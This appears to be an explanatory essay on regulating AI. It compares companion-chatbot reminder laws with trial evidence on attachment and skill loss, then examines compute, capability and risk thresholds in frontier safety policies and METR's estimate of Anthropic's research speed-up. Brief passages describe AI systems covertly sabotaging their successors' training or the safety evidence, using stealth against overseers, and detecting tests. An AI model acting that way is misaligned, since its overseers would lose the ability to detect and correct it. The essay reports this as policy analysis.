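Nobody has followed chatbot users for long enough to learn which early signs predict later harm, but several governments already require companion chatbot operators to show users a reminder after a set time. The threshold is one, two or three hours of continuous conversation, depending on the law. Users can close the reminder and keep talking, so these rules are much weaker than limits on vinyl chloride or ultraviolet light, which cap the exposure itself.

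### What the laws require

About a dozen American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by June 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Some of these laws require reminders for everyone and some only for minors. The table shows the rules in five of these states and in China.

| Place | In force from | Interval | Users covered | Content of the reminder |
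|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | 3 hours | Everyone | Not a human |
| California | 1 January 2026 | 3 hours | Known minors | Take a break; not a human |
| China | 15 July 2026 | 2 hours | Everyone | Watch the time |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | 3 hours | Known or likely minors | Take a break; not a human |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | 1 hour for minors, 3 hours for others | Everyone | Not a human |
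| Connecticut | 1 January 2027 | 1 hour for minors, 3 hours for others | Everyone | Not a human |

MultiState also lists Colorado, Iowa and Rhode Island as requiring reminders every three hours for everyone, and Idaho and Nebraska as requiring them for minors. It groups Georgia with New York, but Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* groups Georgia with Washington and Connecticut, which require hourly reminders for minors.

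According to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026), operators of AI companions in Connecticut can keep a written notice on the screen throughout the conversation instead of giving timed reminders. They must do one or the other only if a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human.

The timer for reminders is also easy to reset. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that California's law covers "continuing" interactions but does not define how long a pause must be to restart the count. A teenager who talks for two hours, eats dinner and talks for two more may never see a reminder.

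Even a user who doesn't pause may stop before the three-hour reminder. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), citing a statistics website, puts average use of Character.AI, a popular companion service, at around two hours a day. If that is right, an average user could do all of a day's talking in one sitting and stop about an hour before the reminder was due.

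China's rules began as a draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025). Under Article 17, anyone who used a human-like chatbot for more than two hours without stopping would get a pop-up telling them to pause. The final measures, published in April 2026, keep the two-hour interval but soften the message. In the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), Article 18 requires operators to remind users every two hours to mind how long they have been using the service.

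Under the full text of the measures, the two-hour reminder applies to any continuous use, and providers must separately remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to an AI. Some summaries make the two-hour rule look narrower. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), for example, lists it among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence. The measures do not define dependence or set a numerical threshold for it.

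Chinese minors get more protection. Operators may not offer them virtual partners or virtual relatives, and need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must also provide a "minor mode" in which users can set a time limit. This comes closest to an exposure limit, but the measures do not specify how long it should be.

### Where the numbers came from

The 2006 sunbed committee published the reasoning behind its figure of 0.3 watts per square metre, so anyone could check it, but the chatbot intervals are not based on any such calculation.

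In April 2025, California's bill included a three-hour reminder for all users, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The Assembly committee described the same reminder in July and did not explain why it was set at three hours. Late amendments then limited the reminder to users known to be minors. An analysis for the California Legislature said the bill had lost some supporters over these and other changes.

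The findings in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) cite concerns about emotional dependency, sexual material and the reinforcement of suicidal thoughts, and describe minors as being at greater risk. That is a reason to treat minors more strictly than adults, but it doesn't justify a particular interval between notices, such as one hour rather than two, or three rather than one. Jon Pincus, who writes a newsletter on privacy, told legislators in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* that a notice every three hours was not enough to counter the steady manipulation of a chatbot that calls itself "I". Pincus did not offer a better-founded number, and it is hard to see where one could have come from.

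The content of the reminders doesn't fit their purpose very well either. New York's governor said they were meant to "interrupt extended use" (*Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*), but they only tell people that they are not talking to a human. In California, trade groups objected that general-purpose chatbots seldom deceive anyone about being human, and the Assembly committee replied that the bill was about emotional entanglement as well as deception. That is a fair defence of the bill as a whole, but a reminder that the chatbot is artificial mainly addresses deception.

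### Trials of AI companionship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a dose–response experiment on companionship, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They enrolled 2,028 British adults, 1,996 of whom then talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The dose was the chatbot's warmth, which the researchers controlled with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. A multiplier, λ, set the strength of the push. At λ = 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as usual. At λ = 1 it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, confided in the user and showed interest in a relationship. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five λ levels (−1, −0.5,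 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

After one conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant versions, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the distant ones. Participants rated the two kinds as equally helpful throughout.

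Attachment, by contrast, increased. Once a week, participants rated how far they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. Their ratings were 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose by about 2 points a week across all versions. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less that the chatbot understood them.

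Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction. They sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and their distress rose or fell, and classed 23% as showing the pattern. With only four weekly ratings of distress, some people probably landed in that group by chance, so the figure doesn't mean that 23% were becoming dependent. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one. When the conversations were also personal, it was one more for every 11.

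Distress rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so part of the rise may have been a reaction to the trial ending. A behavioural test at the end also let people spend a little extra time saying goodbye. After a month of use, participants were twice as likely to do so (44%) as people in a second study who had talked to the chatbot only once. Some may have said goodbye out of politeness rather than affection, but politeness alone wouldn't easily explain the difference. The two studies drew on the same pool of people, but didn't randomly assign them between the studies.

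A month of conversation had no measurable effect on mental health. The relationship-seeking versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations and social health by 0.04, neither distinguishable from zero. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health at the end than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-conversation study suggests that talking about politics helped a little and talking about personal matters made no difference.

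*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other large trial, which also lasted four weeks. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

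The two results are compatible. Fang and colleagues had half as many participants, spread over nine combinations of voice and topic, so they could have missed an effect the size of the one on separation distress. Giving a chatbot an engaging voice is also different from having it claim to have feelings.

Heavier users in the Fang trial had worse outcomes, which a regulator might cite to justify limiting hours, but those people may have been worse off to begin with. Neither trial randomly assigned people to different amounts of time. Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth and kept the minutes roughly the same, while Fang and colleagues let people choose how long to use it. The trials therefore provide a dose–response curve for warmth but not for time spent, which is the measure the laws are based on.

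### Trials of skill loss

For loss of skill, researchers have a more direct early measurement. They can take the AI away and see how people perform.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only books and notes, while students who had used the tutor version did about as well as that group.

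A smaller experiment on programming found a similar loss and little gain. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant finished slightly sooner, but the difference could have been due to chance. They averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those who had worked without it. People who had asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than people who had let it write the code.

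Both experiments were about learning something for the first time. The evidence that practised experts lose skills comes mainly from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

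A fall of that size matters to patients. But the study compared two periods and wasn't a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. It also covered only a few months on either side of the change, so we can't know from it whether the doctors would have kept getting worse, or how quickly they would have recovered if someone had switched the AI off.

Limiting hours of use would be a poor response to any of these results. The Turkish students spent the same amount of time with either chatbot, but only one left them worse off. A rule about how the chatbot responds when a student asks for an answer would probably protect more learning than a time limit. For doctors, the natural rule would be to require a minimum number of unassisted procedures, but nobody has yet measured how many are enough.

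### Trying to calculate a daily limit

Suppose a regulator wants to cap time with companion chatbots and calculates the limit the way toxicologists would. The best available proxy is separation distress. It is a plausible early stage of dependence, and people in the Kirk trial who reported more of it were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but it could also be ordinary fondness.

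The next step is to find the highest dose with no adverse effect. The only daily dose in the Kirk trial was five to ten minutes, and at that dose distress rose under every version of the chatbot. On a strict reading there is no harmless dose in the data, so the regulator has to start from a harmful one and divide by up to 10 for that. Another factor of 10 covers differences among people, since the participants were ordinary adults and the people of most concern are teenagers and the very lonely. A third covers the step from four weeks to years. No factor for animals is needed:

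10 minutes ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.01 minutes, or 0.6 seconds a day

A more relaxed regulator might decide that feeling a bit sad is not an adverse effect, and that only a decline in mental health counts. Since a relationship-seeking chatbot made no measurable difference to mental health, ten minutes becomes the harmless dose:

10 minutes ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.1 minutes, or 6 seconds a day

Neither number is a usable limit, since six seconds is barely enough time to type a greeting. The tenfold difference between them comes from a judgement about what counts as harm, which more data from the trial could not settle.

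The official intervals, by contrast, are long. A three-hour session is at least 18 times as long as any conversation in the trial. The participants' 20 conversations over a month, at five to ten minutes each, added up to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes. A New Yorker can spend about that long with a chatbot in one evening before the law requires an interruption. The method relies on dividing, but a regulator would have to multiply ten minutes by 18 to reach three hours.

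This doesn't show that three hours is dangerous. Nobody in the trial talked for an hour, so the highest harmless dose could be far above ten minutes. A toxicologist with data on only one very low dose would have the same problem and would ask for a study of higher doses.

The regulator could instead limit the chatbot's warmth, which the trial did test at several levels. But attachment was greatest at a moderate level, λ = 0.5, and lower at λ = 1, where the chatbot's displays of emotion seem to have put people off. Lowering the dose of a chemical normally makes it no more harmful, but a regulator who had tested only λ = 1 and set a ceiling on warmth just below it would have allowed the level that produced the most attachment.

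Recent models are also close to that level. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models became more relationship-seeking each year. The median 2025 model corresponded to about λ = 0.28.

Uncertainty factors don't work on the λ scale. Dividing a dose in milligrams by ten gives a smaller dose because zero milligrams means none of the substance. But λ = 0 means the usual behaviour of one particular model, which is already somewhat friendly. Dividing 0.5 by ten gives 0.05, which is slightly warmer than that model's usual behaviour, while dividing −0.5 by ten gives −0.05, which makes a distant chatbot friendlier.

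The drop at λ = 1 may not hold outside the trial. The participants were a cross-section of British adults who could not choose their version. People who seek out a very affectionate companion presumably like intense affection, so the curve could keep rising among them.

Even with a well-behaved curve, the regulator could not convert sadness into harm, because nobody knows how many people who report a given level of separation distress after a month are dependent on a chatbot five years later. The surrogate paradox is also a real possibility. An operator could reduce sadness at the end of a conversation by having the chatbot promise to be there tomorrow, and that might well deepen the dependence.

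The trial does support a comparison between designs. The relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment than the distant ones and were no more helpful, which is a decent argument for restraining relationship-seeking behaviour even without a numerical limit. Some of the new laws take this approach. Washington's bill prohibits chatbots from feigning distress when a minor tries to leave, and China's measures forbid operators to make dependence a goal of the service. But a regulator shouldn't push for the coldest design possible. At λ = −1, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt worse for it, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels.

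### Whether reminders and time caps work

The best evidence on reminders comes from social media. By default, TikTok shows teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes of use a day, which they can dismiss by entering a passcode. TikTok found that the prompt reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by about 1.4%, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024. This prompt comes much sooner than any of the chatbot reminders and takes more effort to dismiss.

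In the Kirk trial, attachment to the chatbot grew even though everyone knew that they were talking to an AI and most still thought of it as more like a tool than a friend. There is little sign that users had forgotten what they were talking to, and a reminder might work better if they had. A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot did make people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, by about 5 points out of 100, but the legal reminders don't mention consciousness.

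China has set a hard limit on how long under-18s can play online video games. From late 2019 they could play for up to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. In 2021 China cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Companies enforce the limits by checking players' identities.

Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined the first of these rules in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, using records of about seven billion hours of play from before and after the rule. Heavy play did not become less common, and accounts were slightly more likely to be played heavily in a given week. But the records did not distinguish children from adults, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children. They also covered only some games and ended before the much stricter rule of 2021.

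The stricter rule seems to have had more effect. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. The true fall was probably smaller, because Tencent counted only the accounts it had identified as belonging to minors, and children are known to borrow their parents' accounts. The change is still much larger than the one TikTok's prompt produced. A hard cap backed by identity checks can apparently reduce recorded use, but neither set of figures measures whether the children were better off.

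Identity checks would be harder to apply to AI companionship. A third of the participants in the Kirk trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. China's measures exempt work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, and several American laws have similar exemptions. A teenager cut off by a companion app could therefore have the same conversation with a homework helper.

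Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human might also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study companion apps, argued in 2026 that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. These users already know what the reminder tells them, and it might make an isolated person think about having nobody else there. The argument is based on what users have told researchers, not on a trial of reminders.

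A hard cap could increase separation distress when it is introduced, even if it was gradually making people less dependent. It would end the conversation every day whether or not the user was ready, and participants in the Kirk trial were saddest in the week when they were about to lose the chatbot. A regulator who had chosen separation distress as a proxy might conclude that the limit had failed and withdraw it.

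## Setting a limit on what AI systems can do

Limits on how long people use a chatbot, or on how warm it is, protect the people who use it. Some of the harms people fear most from AI would come from what the most capable systems can do, so they would also reach people who never use AI. Legislators and AI companies have turned to capability limits to address these harms.

### From training compute to harm

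Developers train an AI system by running a huge number of calculations on specialised chips. Engineers call this total training compute, and systems trained with more of it usually score better on tests. Test scores are evidence of a system's capability, meaning what it can do outside the test. Capability creates risk, and how much depends on who can use the system and what safeguards it has. Some of that risk may eventually turn into harm.

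A limit on an AI system can be based on compute, capability or risk. A compute threshold takes effect when training uses more than a set number of calculations. A capability threshold takes effect when tests suggest that the system can do something dangerous. A risk threshold sets the highest tolerable probability of some harm, and the developer has to show that the system stays below it. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure but the least directly related to the harm.

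### Compute thresholds

Engineers estimate the training compute of an ordinary language model as 6 × N × D. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Llama-3.1-70B, the model in the British companionship trial, has about 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

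In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would pause work on systems trained on 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had staff and rules. Llama-3.1-70B falls just below that threshold. A compute threshold won't cover every kind of harm, including harms from AI companionship, which the bill isn't about.

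The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can calculate a system's training compute before training starts. An inspector can check that figure against the number of chips and how long they ran, and nobody has to agree on which tests matter. The threshold also covers a system before anyone knows what it can do.

But compute measures only exposure, like the level of a solvent in a worker's blood, and its relation to harm keeps changing because developers learn to get more out of the same calculations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, then increases ninefold.

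If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations will, after t years, allow as much effective compute as

10^25 × g^t

With g = 3, that is 27 × 10^25 after three years. By then, a developer could also rebuild a system that needs 10^25 operations today with only about 3.7 × 10^23, which is far below the threshold.

The threefold figure is an illustration, but other evidence also points to fast change. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. These are the costs of running a model, not training it, and they also fall when chips get cheaper or companies cut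 their prices, so the 13-fold rate can't simply replace g in the formula. Still, some of the drop probably comes from small models doing what only large ones used to do, and a compute threshold misses those small models.

If a regulator lowered the compute threshold every year to keep up, the threshold would cover more and more developers, including small ones whose systems do nothing new. A fixed threshold would also cover more systems each year, because companies keep spending more on training. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which systems to test than for deciding which to forbid.

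### Capability thresholds

Most developers' own policies use capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, lists twelve companies that have published such policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is based on thresholds the company calls critical capability levels. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then finds the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

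OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A model that reaches the High level must have adequate safeguards before the company releases it. A model that reaches the Critical level must also have safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

A capability threshold depends on what a system can do and not on how much computing went into it, so it doesn't loosen as algorithms improve, and it doesn't restrict large but harmless systems. But someone has to infer capability from a test. The score will be too low if the testers haven't found the best instructions or tools for the system, and it can be too high because test questions are usually tidier than real work. Results are also harder to interpret when a model detects signs of a test. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in detail which tests will show whether a system has crossed the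 company's thresholds.

### Stating a tolerable probability

A risk threshold is closest to what people care about. It also accounts for a developer's safeguards, since a very capable system under tight control might be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download. Radiation limits have been based on risk since 1977, when the International Commission on Radiological Protection compared its dose limit with the risk of dying in an ordinary safe job.

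The commission could do that because it had data on atomic-bomb survivors. Nobody has anything similar for AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to use an AI system to build a weapon, safeguards fail 1% of the time, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds after they fail. The expected number of successes is

10 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a year

or about one in 10,000 years. If each of the three numbers could be ten times higher or lower, the true figure could be anywhere between one in 10 million years and one in ten. A threshold of one in 100,000 would sound precise, but no one could say whether the system met it.

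The calculation may still be worth doing, because it shows which number the conclusion depends on. If the low estimate of risk depends mostly on the assumption that safeguards fail only 1% of the time, testers know to check that assumption first. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. It does not attach a probability, and it acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

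### Sudden misuse and slow harm

Some capability thresholds are meant to prevent sudden misuse. Anthropic has one for systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also have thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI has already had to act on its threshold. After testing a new model, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

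For misuse of this kind, a test can closely resemble the harm. For example, testers can ask a model to break into a laboratory computer. They still have to guess how many people would try this outside the laboratory and how often safeguards would stop them. But the harm would follow soon after the misuse, so people would probably discover within months or a few years if a threshold was much too high. Rare catastrophes are an exception, because years without one are only weak evidence that the threshold is low enough.

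Automated AI research is different because the harm would come after several steps, none of them harmful when it happens. AI systems that do the work of AI researchers could produce better systems, which would then do the research faster. Anthropic warns that this could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. People would have less time to check each system before the next one arrived, and might come to rely on systems they didn't understand.

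The clearest example of a slow harm in Anthropic's policy is loss of human control. The threshold for it covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. For instance, a system used inside an AI company might influence how its successors are trained, or alter the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic notes that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. Testers therefore can't wait for the outcome and have to look for the abilities that sabotage would require.

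Google DeepMind does something similar with what it calls a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness (a system's knowledge of its own circumstances). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes tiers for loss of control. Stealth is a fairly good proxy for secret sabotage, because a system that can't hide what it does would probably be caught. It is no use as a proxy for a gradual loss of control over institutions, because a court could hand more and more of its decisions to a system that had no ability to deceive anyone.

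### How three companies define automated research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI research. Some describe a speed-up that has already happened or is expected, and others describe the ability to replace researchers.

| Company | Faster research or progress | Replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly due in large part to automation | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost |
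| OpenAI, High | As helpful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | The model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

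Anthropic's entries come from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's date from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's use the September 2025 wording. The company's April 2026 revision kept critical levels for AI research but merged them with its rules on misaligned systems, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

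OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger speed-up than Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, double the rate means 9², or 81-fold growth. OpenAI's Critical level amounts to five times the rate, which would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold growth. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines, but OpenAI could be well past Anthropic's threshold before it reached its own Critical level. It would probably have reached its High level long before.

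Anthropic also distinguishes faster AI progress from more productive researchers. Doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the rate at which AI improves, because good ideas may get harder to find or the available chips may already be fully used. A survey in which a company's staff reported feeling twice as productive would therefore not show that the company had crossed the threshold.

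A measured speed-up is close to the outcome that matters, but it arrives late. Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. By the time it is sure the rate has doubled, it may have been using the models responsible for months. The policy allows it to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one, which helps if its forecasts are good.

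Thresholds based on replacing researchers could in principle give earlier warning, because a company can test a model before using it widely. But these thresholds are high. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate the whole job. The thresholds can also be vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that OpenAI hasn't explained what would distinguish a superhuman research scientist from current models that are superhuman at narrow tasks. It adds that self-improvement was the only risk category for which OpenAI listed no outside evaluator when it released GPT-5.5.

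A company that crosses one of these thresholds doesn't necessarily have to stop development. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not promise to follow alone. It argued that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but a threshold limits capability much less if a company can cross it when its rivals do than if the company must stop there.

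Voluntary limits can be strict. Dow's own guideline for vinyl chloride was ten times stricter than the legal ceiling. But anyone could measure the gas in a factory's air, whereas only the AI company itself has most of the data needed to tell how fast its AI research is going.

### Measuring whether progress has doubled

In a document published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

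METR then spent eleven weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

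| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |

So Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had probably come close to doubling, but the evidence can't settle which side of two it was on. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or near 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes. Its tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that would mean AI alone had raised the rate by a factor of about 1.7:

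1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The baseline in Anthropic's policy is progress made without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping a good deal by the middle of 2025, the comparison with that period understates the speed-up.

Most of the benchmarks have clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR had earlier found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February report was even weaker evidence. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

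METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. An early warning should come while the risk is still low, just as a 10% fall in a blood enzyme comes well before a pesticide makes someone ill. The threshold therefore can't be read as the point where a system becomes dangerous.

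Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a reasonable worry if faster AI research is the danger, but the removal means the public has to trust METR's judgement. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have a federal centre track how far AI systems develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

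### The share of code that AI writes

Measuring the rate of progress takes months and private data, so a quicker proxy would be convenient. One candidate is the share of a company's code that AI writes. Companies can measure this every week, and using AI to write code seems to be an early stage of automating research, since much AI research consists of writing and running code.

A high share doesn't necessarily mean much faster progress, though. Suppose that coding takes up a fraction f of the work of AI research, and that AI makes coding s times faster and nothing else faster. The whole job then speeds up by

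1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If coding is 40% of the work and AI makes it five times as fast, research goes 1.47 times as fast. If AI made coding instantaneous, research would still go only 1.67 times as fast, because people would have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and make sense of the results. For research to double in speed, coding would have to be at least half of the work to begin with, and even then progress might not double.

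The share of code written by AI can also rise without saving anyone any work. If engineers write as much as before and AI adds three times that amount, AI's share is 75% but the engineers are no less busy. Near the top of the scale, small increases in the share can reflect large changes, as when a rise from 90% to 99% cuts the part that people write by a factor of ten.

A more useful figure would be the share of code changes that still need a person to steer or contribute. This measures the human work that remains, so it should fall as AI takes over the job. But it counts a change that needs one sentence of guidance the same as one that needs a week of guidance.

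A regulator could also test research ability directly, for instance by asking a model to invent a training method as good as one that people have recently discovered but the model has not seen. The test stops working once that discovery gets into the training data, and someone then has to find a new one. A poor result could be falsely reassuring, because models may speed up progress substantially by engineering, running experiments and fixing errors, without inventing anything important.

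Researchers would need figures on both code and progress from many companies to estimate the trial-level validity of the share of code written by AI, and METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Even with those figures, the share would probably be a poor threshold, because a high share is compatible with very different rates of progress. A low share would be more informative, because it is hard to see how AI could be automating research at a company where people still wrote nearly all the code.

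### Safety buffers and uncertainty factors

Some AI developers leave a safety buffer by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level, much as toxicologists use uncertainty factors. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a buffer measured in effective compute. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level.

A buffer allows for the growth in a model's ability between tests. If a company tests a model each time its effective compute has grown fourfold, the buffer has to be larger than fourfold, or the model could pass the threshold between tests. The buffer also has to allow for users who get more out of the model than the testers did. Developers can gather evidence on both by tracking how scores rise with compute and by retesting old models with better tools.

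A buffer of this kind gives less time when AI research speeds up. Take a tenfold buffer, the same size as the usual uncertainty factor. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the model will use up the buffer in

log 10 ÷ log 9 ≈ 1.05 years

or a little over twelve months. If progress doubles, so that effective compute grows 81-fold a year, the same buffer lasts about six months. That is when a company would most need the extra time to prepare its safeguards. A buffer stated in months would not shrink in this way, but the company would have to forecast its own progress in order to use one.

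Thresholds based on the rate of progress need a different buffer, to allow for errors in measuring it. The top of METR's 95% interval was about 1.5 times its main estimate. If future measurements are equally uncertain, a company that wants to be fairly sure the true rate is below two would have to act once the measured rate reached about

2 ÷ (2.8 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 1.36

Anthropic's policy has no such lower trigger for this threshold, though it says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

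These buffers allow for the gap between a test result and a capability threshold. The tenfold factor for longer exposure allows for the gap between a short-term effect and long-run harm, which toxicologists have measured for many pesticides. No one has measured the long-run harm from any AI system that crossed a research threshold. If a speed-up of 1.5 is already enough to make people lose control, or a speed-up of three is harmless, then Anthropic's threshold is in the wrong place, and a buffer below it will be too.

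### Precursor traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill also uses capability thresholds. Its main target is superintelligence, which nobody has built. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the text of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Stan, the bill itself sets a somewhat higher threshold, a system that outperforms people in most areas or tasks.

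To stop developers before they get that far, the bill would also ban systems with any of six traits that could lead to superintelligence, each called a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and mentions hacking into computers as another. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The ban covers developing, possessing, funding or releasing such a system, and violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

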